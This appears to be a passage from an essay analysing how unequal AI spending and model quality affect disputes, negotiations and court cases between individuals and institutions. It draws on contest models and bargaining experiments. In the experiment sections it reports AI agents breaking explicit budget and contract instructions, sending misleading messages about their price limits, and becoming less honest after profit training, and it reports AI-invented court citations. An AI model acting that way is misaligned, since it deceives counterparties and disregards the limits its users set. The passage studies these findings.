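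These exponents describe training compute, so they don't apply directly when a company and a customer have the same model and the company's advantage is in inference. Jones also varied how far ahead his agents searched during a game, and found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in the compute used during play. In Hex, a training exponent of 1 would therefore correspond to an inference exponent of about 0.85, and 1.3 to about 1.1. At 0.85, a player with 100 times the opponent's inference compute still wins 98% of games.

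*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the ratio higher for language models, at roughly 25 times as much inference compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Catching up by running a much weaker model for longer would therefore be expensive.

An insurance appeal is very different from a game of Hex. In Hex, both players see the whole board and the rules decide who has won. The Hex agents were also tiny by today's standards. An appeal turns partly on facts that neither side can change, and a human reviewer may stop reading after two pages. These two features of appeals should make *r* lower than in Hex, but estimating it would require data from real disputes in which the two sides' spending varied.

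### Who would choose to outspend

The formula treats spending as given, but companies and customers choose how much to spend. Suppose two sides fight over a prize worth *V* to each of them, with *r* = 1. One more dollar raises the first side's chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so it should keep spending until

V × y / (x + y)² = 1

The other side reasons in the same way. Since both sides want the prize equally, they spend equally, and with *x* = *y* the condition becomes *V*/4*x* = 1, so each side spends *V*/4. Neither can then do better by changing only its own spending, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

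If $1,000 is at stake, each side spends $250, however wealthy it is. A side that spent $900 would win the case more often, but the extra wins would be worth less than the extra cost. The two sides together spend half the prize, and each wins half the time, as they would if both had spent $10.

*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) gives a more general condition for a contest in which the two sides pay different prices for effort. When they value the prize equally, their efforts are inversely proportional to those prices. A company that paid half as much per token as its customer would use twice as many tokens and, at *r* = 1, win two-thirds of the time. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) also lets the players value the prize differently, which matters more for individuals and institutions.

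Suppose a customer disputes a $1,000 charge, and the company has charged 49 other people the same amount on the same basis. If the ruling will settle all 50 cases, she has $1,000 at stake and the company has $50,000. In equilibrium both sides spend the same fraction of their stakes, so the company spends 50 times as much as she does. That fraction depends on *r*.

| Value of *r* | Customer spends | Company spends | Company's chance of winning |
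|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19 | $961 | 98% |
| 0.5 | $54 | $2,714 | 88% |
| 0.1 | $24 | $1,203 | 60% |

At *r* = 1 the customer spends only $19, although she would have spent $250 against an opponent with the same stake. Even if she has plenty of money, spending more isn't worth it against a company that will outspend her. On average she comes out 38 cents ahead. If all fifty customers brought the case together and shared the cost, they would have as much at stake as the company and would win half the time.

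In a dispute over a $50 overcharge, the phone company outspends the customer because it can use the ruling again in later disputes. Marc Galanter calls this kind of litigant a "repeat player". If the ruling applied only to her, the company would have no more at stake than she does and no reason to spend more.

### Budgets, subsidies and spending limits

Sometimes the individual has more at stake. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that would cost it $2,000 and is worth $20,000 to the patient. At *r* = 1, the patient should spend $1,653 and the insurer $165, and she would win 91% of the time. If she has only $50, the insurer's best reply is to spend $266, and her chance of winning falls to 16%. Wealth does matter here, because it determines whether she can afford to spend the $1,653.

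A subsidy would help this patient a great deal. If a public programme added $450 of free computing to her $50, the insurer's best response would be to spend $500 too, and she would win half the time. The customer with the $1,000 charge would gain much less. If she got $250 of free computing for her case and the company knew it, the company would raise its spending to about $3,286, and her chance of winning would rise from 2% to 7%. Subsidies help people who can't afford to fight for something valuable, but they do little for people with small claims against an opponent that has a great deal to lose.

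A limit on both sides' spending would suit that customer better. If neither side could spend more than $50, both would spend the full amount and she would win half the time. It would also save money in equal contests, where each side's spending mostly cancels out the other's. But the limit would be hard to enforce, because a tribunal can restrict the length of the company's submissions but can't easily see how many drafts the company's AI wrote first, or how much of the research came from earlier cases.

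The sums in these examples also show that *r* = 1 is a strong assumption. With GPT-6.2 Astra, one attempt at a typical appeal costs about $2.40, so the patient's $1,653 would pay for nearly 700 attempts. The last hundred seem very unlikely to find anything new in the same medical records.

### Good-enough answers and the option to walk away

Many tasks have an answer that can't be improved much. Once an assistant has found the policy clause that covers a treatment, the insurer can't remove that clause by running its own model for longer. Similarly, Neumann and Gros's Connect Four agents stopped improving when they reached perfect play, and extra computing gives neither of two perfect players an advantage.

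Limits like this protect individuals only if the other side can't change the standard for success. A court deciding whether a payment arrived on time will reach the same answer however much each side spends. A landlord choosing the best of 80 applications has no fixed standard, so a good application is less likely to succeed when everyone else's improves.

In bargaining, the side with the better AI can win no more than the surplus, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,500 a month for a flat because a similar one is available at that price, and the landlord would accept $1,400. The surplus is $100 a month. If the landlord's AI is far better than the tenant's, he can take the whole $100, but he can't get $1,600, because she would rent the other flat. In the main game of Liu and colleagues, the surplus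 was 20, so even a perfect negotiator could win no more than that.

An assistant can therefore help its user most by improving her alternatives. If it finds another flat for $1,440, the landlord can win at most $40 from her, however much he spends on computing. In Emerson's terms, she depends less on him. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment mid-year usually has no comparable alternative. She may have to go without if she loses the dispute, so the insurer's advantage could make her lose nearly all the value of the treatment.

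The protection also fails if the assistant agrees to a deal it should refuse. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested AI agents on supply contracts. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains from trade, but some models were less reliable than others at refusing contracts that left them worse off than no contract. Zhang and colleagues also found that leading models nearly always close a deal, but that their share of the surplus varies considerably. A tenant can cheaply guard against the worst mistakes by having ordinary software reject any rent above $1,500, whatever the model recommends.

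Delay can also reduce the surplus. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 for theoretically ideal bargainers. After losses from delay, they kept 66.2% of the possible gains, against 96.4% for the ideal. A tenant who has to move out on Friday loses more from a long negotiation than a landlord with several flats, and an AI that can keep arguing all night could make it easy for the landlord to use delay as a tactic.

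### What falling prices change

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, for example, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Other estimates vary a lot by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another.

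When a task has a good-enough answer, a fall in the price of AI helps people with little money. Suppose each pass through a patient's records costs $1 and finds half of the useful facts that earlier passes missed. A patient with $2 finds 75% of them, and an insurer with $20 finds practically all of them. If the price falls 13-fold, the patient's $2 pays for 26 passes and she also finds practically all of them, so the insurer no longer gains anything by spending ten times as much.

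Prices also fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score fell at an initial rate of 75-fold a year, which slowed to 4.7-fold after two years. They suggest that suppliers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. At the average rate of decline, a task that only institutions can afford today, at $300 a time, would cost about $23 after one year.

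The same price fall doesn't change either side's chance of winning a contest if both benefit from it equally. An insurer that spends ten times as much as a patient gets ten times as many tokens both before and after the fall. Multiplying both *x* and *y* by 13 leaves *p* the same, so at *r* = 1 the patient's chance stays at 9%. The fall doesn't save either side money. With $1,000 at stake, each still spends $250 and gets 13 times as many tokens, which cancel out the other side's.

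These price estimates cover only the cost of running a model to reach a given score. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that completing real work also involves failed attempts, extra software and a person who signs off on the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the drop in prices was due to AI companies selling at a loss. If much of it was, prices could rise part of the way back.

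The need for human checking weakens the assumption that both sides benefit equally from cheaper AI. Suppose that for each unit of effort in a dispute, a customer pays $1 for tokens and spends $10 worth of her own time checking the work, while the company pays $1 for tokens and $1 for staff. If both have the same amount at stake, the company puts in 5.5 times as much effort and, at *r* = 1, wins 85% of the time. If tokens then become 13 times cheaper, her cost per unit falls from $11 to $10.08 and the company's from $2 to $1.08, so the company puts in 9.4 times as much effort and wins 90% of the time. Cheaper AI helps the customer keep up only if it also reduces the time she spends checking its work.

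## Experiments in which AI agents of unequal strength bargain

Researchers have let two sides haggle using different models to measure how much a better model is worth to the side that has it. Some of these experiments also measure other influences on the result, such as how soon each side needs a deal and how much it knows about the other. They are more common than experiments that give a company and a customer the same model with different budgets, which are rare.

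### A market among Anthropic's employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest of these experiments to ordinary trade. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office agreed to buy and sell their own belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, their prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend. For a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, and the employees could not step in.

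Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about the difference. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets counted. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

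Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare the prices that different agents got for the same thing. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12, or about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

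An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. Opus may also have been better at finding promising trades, in which case the price differences partly reflect which deals went through. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate Opus's effect on prices.

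The people with the weaker agent don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Among 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But participants saw all four sets of results when they answered, while a real customer would see only one and have even less chance of spotting a bad deal.

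The participants were volunteers at an AI company who traded cheap things with colleagues. One asked for a friendly agent because he didn't want his co-workers to see him as a haggler. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive, and that agents working for corporations might have very different incentives. Both sides were also individuals, so the experiment measures how much a better model helps when the two parties are otherwise equal.

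### Weak sellers and weak buyers

An earlier experiment with models that are now old found a similar advantage in simulated sales. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over 50 real products drawn from a list of electronics, vehicles and properties. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price. The seller's also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's had a budget. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

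To measure the financial cost of using a weak agent, the researchers compared the deals that DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, made with itself to those it made with GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. They used the 39 cases in which every pairing reached agreement. Weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, and weak buyers paid about 2% more.

These percentages refer to the price, and a seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage. For example, a dealer who buys a car for $16,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000 makes a profit of $4,000. If a weak agent sells it for 9.5% less, the dealer loses $1,900, almost half of that profit. The percentages are also weak evidence about everyday shopping. The average payment in these cases was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties must account for most of the money.

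The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. This seems unfavourable to customers, because the company is the seller in most consumer markets.

The retail price may explain much of the difference, however. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled only 6.1% below it on average, so a weak buyer that refused to pay more than the retail price had little to lose, while a weak seller could give away the whole margin. A published price protects customers much as another flat at a known rent protects a tenant, but someone negotiating an insurance settlement has no such price.

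Buyers' agents generally won smaller discounts as their budgets grew. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the settings with the largest and smallest discounts. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some also revealed their budget when the seller asked for it, and then paid more than the retail price. A personal assistant that can see its user's bank balance could make the same mistake, so a user may do better to give it a limit for each purchase.

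Weak agents also broke explicit instructions. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the smaller Qwen model exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* later found that GPT-4o-mini accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 36% of negotiations with itself, despite instructions to reject them. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba never did this when they bargained with themselves. People using a very cheap or old assistant therefore risk outright losses that a slightly better one would usually prevent.

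### A better model or more time

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also put a stronger and a weaker model on opposite sides of a supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer can resell it for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini each took both roles. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus.

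| | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The buyer's share was 17 points higher when the buyer had the stronger model, GPT-5.2, and the seller had the weaker one, GPT-5-mini, than when the models were swapped. But an individual usually chooses only her own model, and her gain from a better one depends on the other side's model. A buyer who switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained 10.4 points when the seller had GPT-5-mini, but only 2.7 when the seller had GPT-5.2. A seller who made the same switch gained 6.7 points when the buyer had GPT-5-mini and 14.4 when the buyer had GPT-5.2.

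Suppose a tenant and a landlord divided $100 a month in these shares, with the tenant as the buyer. The tenant pays for the better model first and gains $10.40 a month. The landlord then upgrades too, and the tenant's share falls by $14.40 to $37.90, less than the $41.90 she had when both used the cheap model. She would get even less if she alone went back to it. The seller's advantage when both sides use GPT-5.2 seems peculiar to that model, since the buyer got 53.9% when both used Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But the example shows that each side can have good reason to upgrade even if one of them ends up with less than before.

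Patience affected the split more than the choice between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini did. Both agents were told how quickly a deal would lose value for each of them. A patient side lost 10% of the value with each extra round, and an impatient one lost 60%. When the two models bargained with each other, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus if only the buyer was patient and about 26% if only the seller was. That difference is about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 for the choice of model. When each of the nine models bargained with itself, the experiment's main factors together explained only 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%.

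An insurer can usually wait months, while a patient who needs treatment may not be able to wait a week. A better assistant doesn't make her condition less urgent, and these results suggest the urgency could put her at a greater disadvantage than having the weaker model. A rule that made the insurer pay for treatment until the dispute was settled would remove some of the pressure on her, whichever model she used.

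A patient who can't wait might tell her agent to act as if she could. Researchers compared agents' actual payoffs when their instructions overstated or understated their owners' patience. When waiting cost the owner 30% a round, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if they were told it cost only 10%. Results for buyers varied, and some models did better when they acted less patient than their owners were. The other agent was always given the false figure as fact, so the researchers didn't test whether it would believe a patient who only claimed to be in no hurry.

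General ability also did not reliably predict bargaining strength among models from different companies. Against OpenAI's and Alibaba's best models, Gemini 3 Pro won 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won only 27% as a seller, although it was highly capable in other respects. A customer who picks the assistant with the best overall test scores may not get the best negotiator.

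One result favours the weaker side, because all nine models reached more even splits than game theory predicts. A very impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13% of the surplus, but such buyers got 40%. With the roles reversed, the buyer should get 91%, but buyers got 71%. If companies use ordinary models, customers in a weak position may do better than they would against a ruthless negotiator. This advantage may not last, since the researchers could not tell whether it comes from the training data, from later training that rewards agreeable behaviour, or from something else.

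### Agents that knew more and got less

Companies normally know more than their customers about costs, past settlements and what other people have paid. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that AI agents use this kind of advantage poorly.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested five models on sales of cheap groceries. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named a price at the same time and sent each other a message. They had a deal once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Sometimes one side knew the other's price limit, while the less-informed side knew only the range that its opponent's limit came from. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side should get most of the surplus. In all five models the less-informed side got more, between 58% and 70% of the surplus.

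An invented example shows how this can happen. A shop can't sell a bag of rice for less than $1.80, and a customer will pay up to $2.40. The customer's agent knows only that the shop's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, so it opens at $1.40. The shop's agent knows the customer's limit and opens at $2.30. If both concede at a similar pace, they meet at about $1.85, and the customer gets more than 90% of the surplus. The customer's agent does well because it doesn't know the shop's exact limit and so opens well below it.

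In the experiment, uninformed agents made opening offers beyond the other side's real limit in about two-thirds of trials. Informed agents made slightly less demanding opening offers than agents did when both sides knew everything, and they conceded more later. They also sent misleading messages about their own limits, but this didn't get them better prices.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found something similar in car sales with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers scored each side's result from 0, for walking away, to 1, for its ideal contract. When only the seller had a list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much each side cared about price. An instruction to demand something in return for every concession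 didn't make the deals more efficient, and it raised the share of negotiations that failed from 13% to 20% when both sides were informed.

In both experiments, a model bargained with a copy of itself, so the results don't show how a company's well-informed agent would do against a different assistant. The grocery buyers also had a correct range for the seller's limit, whereas someone disputing a hospital bill may have no idea what the treatment cost.

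A third experiment suggests that information could be worth more to the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models against the same simulated opponent, whose behaviour followed fixed formulas, so they could calculate a nearly ideal strategy and measure how far each model fell short. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap when given the best possible estimate of the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude, but closed all of it when given the exact facts. A company with good records of a returning customer would have information somewhere between the two.

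Training could also remove whatever prevents ordinary models from exploiting an advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus in the setting it had trained for. Training it as a seller moved the price in its favour by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the method. With the second method, the average price exceeded the most the untrained buyer should have paid. The trained agents also became less honest, although the training did not reward deception. When both sides used a jointly trained model, they reached fewer deals and the result favoured sellers.

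Researchers have shown this effect only in one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, not yet in a leading model. If it does appear in leading models, companies would benefit most, since they have the records to train on. A spending limit on a customer's assistant would not stop a specially trained agent from taking most of the surplus below that limit.

### Language models against other negotiating software

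An institution can also negotiate using software other than a language model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with three other programs in a tournament set in a simulated freight market. One program followed fixed rules about when to make concessions, another calculated the offer with the best expected result, and the third imitated offers from earlier simulated negotiations. All twelve bargained over shipping prices with the same set of trading partners, sometimes as the customer and sometimes as the carrier.

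| Opponent | Language model did better | Language model did worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule program | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Calculating and imitating programs | 0 | 32 | 4 |

Two of the four wins over the fixed-rule program overstate the language models' bargaining skill. The program lost an average of $61 a day as a carrier, while a day without a deal counted as zero, so a model could beat it by rarely reaching a deal.

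The language models were all open, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and none was among the best available. Larger models from leading laboratories do better against programs that follow simple rules. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a program that gave up 30% of its remaining room at every step won 39% of the available surplus. GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, won only 19%, but the other 12 language models won between 52% and 69%. Nobody in these studies tested the leading models against programs as good as the two that did best in the freight market.

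The same results are somewhat encouraging for individuals, because at least against this simulated opponent, a person would not have needed the newest or largest model to bargain well. Gemma 4 31B, only slightly larger than the model Willison ran on his laptop, won 64% of the surplus, as much as Google's far more powerful Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than the older Claude Opus 4.6.

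Hardware affected the results of the freight tournament, which ran entirely on one computer with a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. The largest DeepSeek model didn't fit on the card and usually failed to answer within the 90-second limit, so it completed deals on only 2.5% of days. On a data-centre machine it might have answered in time. This is an extreme example of how two users with the same model could get different results because one can't run it fast enough.

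The researchers also ran a larger tournament without language models, which showed how competition can change the value of good bargaining. One carrier program, which had learned to negotiate in one-to-one sessions only, found a customer 62% of the time in a balanced market but 16% of the time when customers were scarce and rival carriers could undercut it. When carriers were scarce and customers had to compete for them, none of the nine customer programs earned significantly more than any other. A tenant's agent would face similar conditions in a city with too few flats.

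### The people who give the instructions

Even with identical models, some people may get better results because they give better instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) gave participants the same model and had them write the instructions for their own agents. The results varied more than when people bargained with each other directly, according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

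Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran an international competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that then completed 182,812 negotiations. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they found that the strategy in the instructions was a central influence on the outcome and that warm language helped in open-ended conversations.

The results of Project Deal point the other way. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their agents were not significantly more likely to sell items and did not buy more cheaply. They did sell items for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for these people's higher initial asking prices.

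These findings conflict less than they seem to. Telling an agent to be tough is only one kind of instruction, and perhaps not a very useful one. Competitors trying to win a tournament presumably wrote much more detailed plans. The price a seller gives an agent is also an instruction. Sellers who asked for more may have owned better things, but some may also have gained by aiming higher.

If instructions matter, a company can spread the cost of good ones over many negotiations. If it spends $100,000 on specialists to write and test instructions that it uses with a million customers, the cost is 10 cents per customer. A customer who values her time at $20 an hour and spends an hour writing her own instructions uses $20 of her time, 200 times as much, on something she can't test and may never use again. The supplier of her assistant could close much of this gap by testing one set of bargaining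 instructions and building them into the product for all its users, but this would help her only if the supplier wanted her to win.

### Unequal models and unequal spending

A stronger model usually costs more to run, so these experiments give some evidence of what money can buy in a negotiation. But a stronger model adds only a few dollars to the cost of a dispute. Kulveit's argument instead concerns an institution that uses the same model as the individual but runs it a hundred times as much.

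There is limited evidence on whether extra computing gets an AI agent a better deal. In one test in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, reasoning for a short, medium or long time before each move. More reasoning led to faster agreement but did not significantly change how the two sides divided the surplus. However, both copies apparently reasoned for the same length of time, so any advantage from longer reasoning could have cancelled out. Liu and colleagues gave extra computing to only one side and found that most of the benefit came from the first increases, but they tested only a few models in simple games.

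None of these experiments put a real company's agent against a real customer's, and none covered a customer without an agent. Qian and colleagues had 216 people, and then GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play the same trading games. At the middle of three difficulty levels, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and the better AI groups about 62%. But people played only with people, and each AI model only with copies of itself, so the results are weak evidence of how someone haggling by hand with a company's AI would do.

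Researchers could directly test how spending affects outcomes. They could collect 1,600 real disputes over bills, give both sides the same model, and randomly assign each side a budget of 10 cents, $1, $10 or $100 to run it. Each of the 16 combinations would cover 100 disputes, and the results would show how quickly the chance of winning rises with spending. The computing would cost at most about $89,000. Recruiting companies would be harder, because they would have to hand over their records and let the researchers limit their spending on each dispute. A large insurer could run much the same experiment on its own cases without publishing the results.

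## Disputes, claims and applications where both sides already use AI

The bargaining experiments kept the rules fixed, but a real tribunal, insurer or employer can change its procedure once people start using AI, and some already have. Large organisations also had advantages in disputes long before AI. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Marc Galanter (1974) traced many of these advantages to experience. He contrasted repeat players, such as insurers, with one-shotters, who rarely deal with the law. A person in a dispute with a company is usually a one-shotter.

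### What an assistant takes away from a repeat player

Of the advantages a repeat player has in a dispute, expertise is the one an AI assistant reduces most. A landlord who evicts ten tenants a year knows the forms, the deadlines and the usual defences. A tenant with a chatbot can now learn most of this in an evening. She still can't find out unpublished information, such as how much the landlord paid the last three tenants who threatened to sue.

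Repeat players also prepare for disputes before they happen. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) gives the example of a manufacturer that expects challenges to a particular part, pays for research to defend it, and improves its legal strategy from one case to the next. A company can also write its standard contract with future disputes in mind. An assistant can explain a harsh clause before its user signs and help her find a company with a better contract, but it can't make the first company remove the clause.

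Large organisations can also spread their risk across many claims. Suppose a company faces 1,000 separate claims for $10,000, each with a 30% chance of success. It can expect to pay about $3 million in total and can budget for that. Each claimant gets $10,000 or nothing, so she may accept an offer of $2,000 even though her claim is worth $3,000 on average. An assistant can work out these odds for her, but with only one claim she cannot spread the risk as the company does.

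Repeat players can also "play for rules", which means considering how a case will affect later ones. A phone company can settle with the customers who have the strongest arguments against a contract clause and let the weakest cases go to a ruling, so that the precedents favour the company. A loyal assistant doesn't prevent this. It would normally tell a customer with a strong case to take a good offer, because she gains nothing from a precedent.

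Familiarity with judges and court clerks is also hard for an assistant to replace, but an assistant may make a customer's threat to continue a dispute more believable by letting her do so for a few dollars. A company's threat to fight is already believable because it has fought before.

Scholars disagree about how much repeat play matters. Galanter predicted that parties with more resources will generally do better because they are more likely to be repeat players, as Epp explains in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs*. *A Classic at 25* objects that nobody had yet shown repeat play to be important in litigation. If companies win mainly because they can afford better lawyers, a cheap assistant could close much of the gap, but it would close much less if they win by choosing which cases to settle.

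### What happens when effort becomes cheap

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of submissions, because people were using AI to write stories. The magazine couldn't read them all and temporarily stopped accepting submissions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a study of American courts.

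The *Clarkesworld* episode suggests a pattern that might hold for other institutions. Many relied on the effort of applying, complaining or suing to limit how many people did so. When AI removes most of that effort, individuals gain at first, but the institution then makes submissions harder again or pays less attention to each one. While *Clarkesworld* was closed, honest writers could not submit either.

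### People without lawyers in American courts

Excluding cases brought by prisoners, about 11% of civil cases in US federal courts from fiscal year 2005 to 2022 involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 up to May.

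The number of cases with lawyers didn't fall, so many of the extra cases probably come from people who would not otherwise have sued. Nearly all the growth is among plaintiffs. The number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896 a year. In federal courts, people seem to be using AI much more to start disputes than to defend themselves.

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group and don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. But the pattern is consistent with AI being a cause. Self-representation rose most in civil rights, consumer credit and similar cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and hardly changed in complex fields such as patents. Filings in 2025 also exceeded the highest earlier figure in all but six states, so a local policy change is unlikely to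 explain the increase.

The researchers also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, including some written by lawyers. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark the researchers cite for the detector did not include legal documents. But the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so it rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers also found signs of AI in state courts, in more than a third of 2026 civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

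Before AI, plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of their federal court cases between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy found little change since. The table covers cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome for people without lawyers | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismisses the case | 60% | 63% |
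| Parties settle | 20% | 23% |
| Clear loss | 19% | 13% |
| Clear win | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Because the number of cases grew, similar percentages mean that more people got something. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The counts don't include how much anyone received, and a defendant may pay a small sum to end a weak case. Still, this is some of the best evidence that AI has helped individuals, and it has done so by letting more of them bring cases.

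There is no sign that AI makes a given complaint more successful. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored complaints by people without lawyers for three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, typical AI vocabulary and a wide range of words. High-scoring complaints had 37% more legal citations per thousand words than other recent ones. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the others, and more of them ended before the defendant had answered. When a court gave judgment for one side, plaintiffs with high-scoring complaints won 6.4% of the time and the others 8.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

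This doesn't show that AI harmed these people's cases. People with strong cases are more likely to find a lawyer, and some people may sue over weak ones only because AI makes it easy. The study also couldn't observe who used AI. But citations did not make up for whatever else these cases lacked.

Cohen-Sasson's results also suggest that the AI-written cases come from many people rather than a few obsessive litigants. About 79% of the high-scoring complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the others. The newcomers don't seem to be mainly the poorest, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who got their court fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

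### How courts and opponents responded

Court cases have become busier, whether or not everyone involved has a lawyer. Shah and Levy counted the motions, replies, orders and other entries on the court's record during the first 180 days of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving someone without a lawyer had 23.3 entries on average, up from 16.9 before AI. Cases with lawyers had 22.5, up from 18.2, probably because lawyers are using AI to write more too. Total entries per court in self-represented cases rose by 158%, but the cases did not take longer to finish.

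An employers' law firm found that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025 (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). A plaintiff who spends $20 on AI can force a company to pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to respond. This gives her some bargaining power even if her case is weak, which is hard to count as a gain in justice.

Judges have reacted most strongly to citations of cases that don't exist. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin contained 712 decisions about content invented by AI, about 90% of them from 2025. Lawyers also submit invented citations. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports at least 1,000 such incidents.

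A lawyer who does this risks professional discipline. People without a lawyer have no licence to lose, so courts have begun to limit some people's right to file instead. In November 2026 a Florida appeal court stopped a disbarred lawyer from submitting papers in his own case because he had allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them generated by AI (Hill, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, 2026). A month earlier an appeal judge in British Columbia warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, 2026). These are individual rulings, and most people who sue on their own in federal court face the same basic procedure as before.

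### The Fair Work Commission

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, hears claims from people who say their employer dismissed them unfairly or violated their rights at work, and many of them have no lawyer. According to its *General Manager statement* (2026), it received 44,039 applications of all kinds in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole of the previous year, which was a record. At that rate, the full year's total would be nearly 53,000. The Commission expected its workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years.

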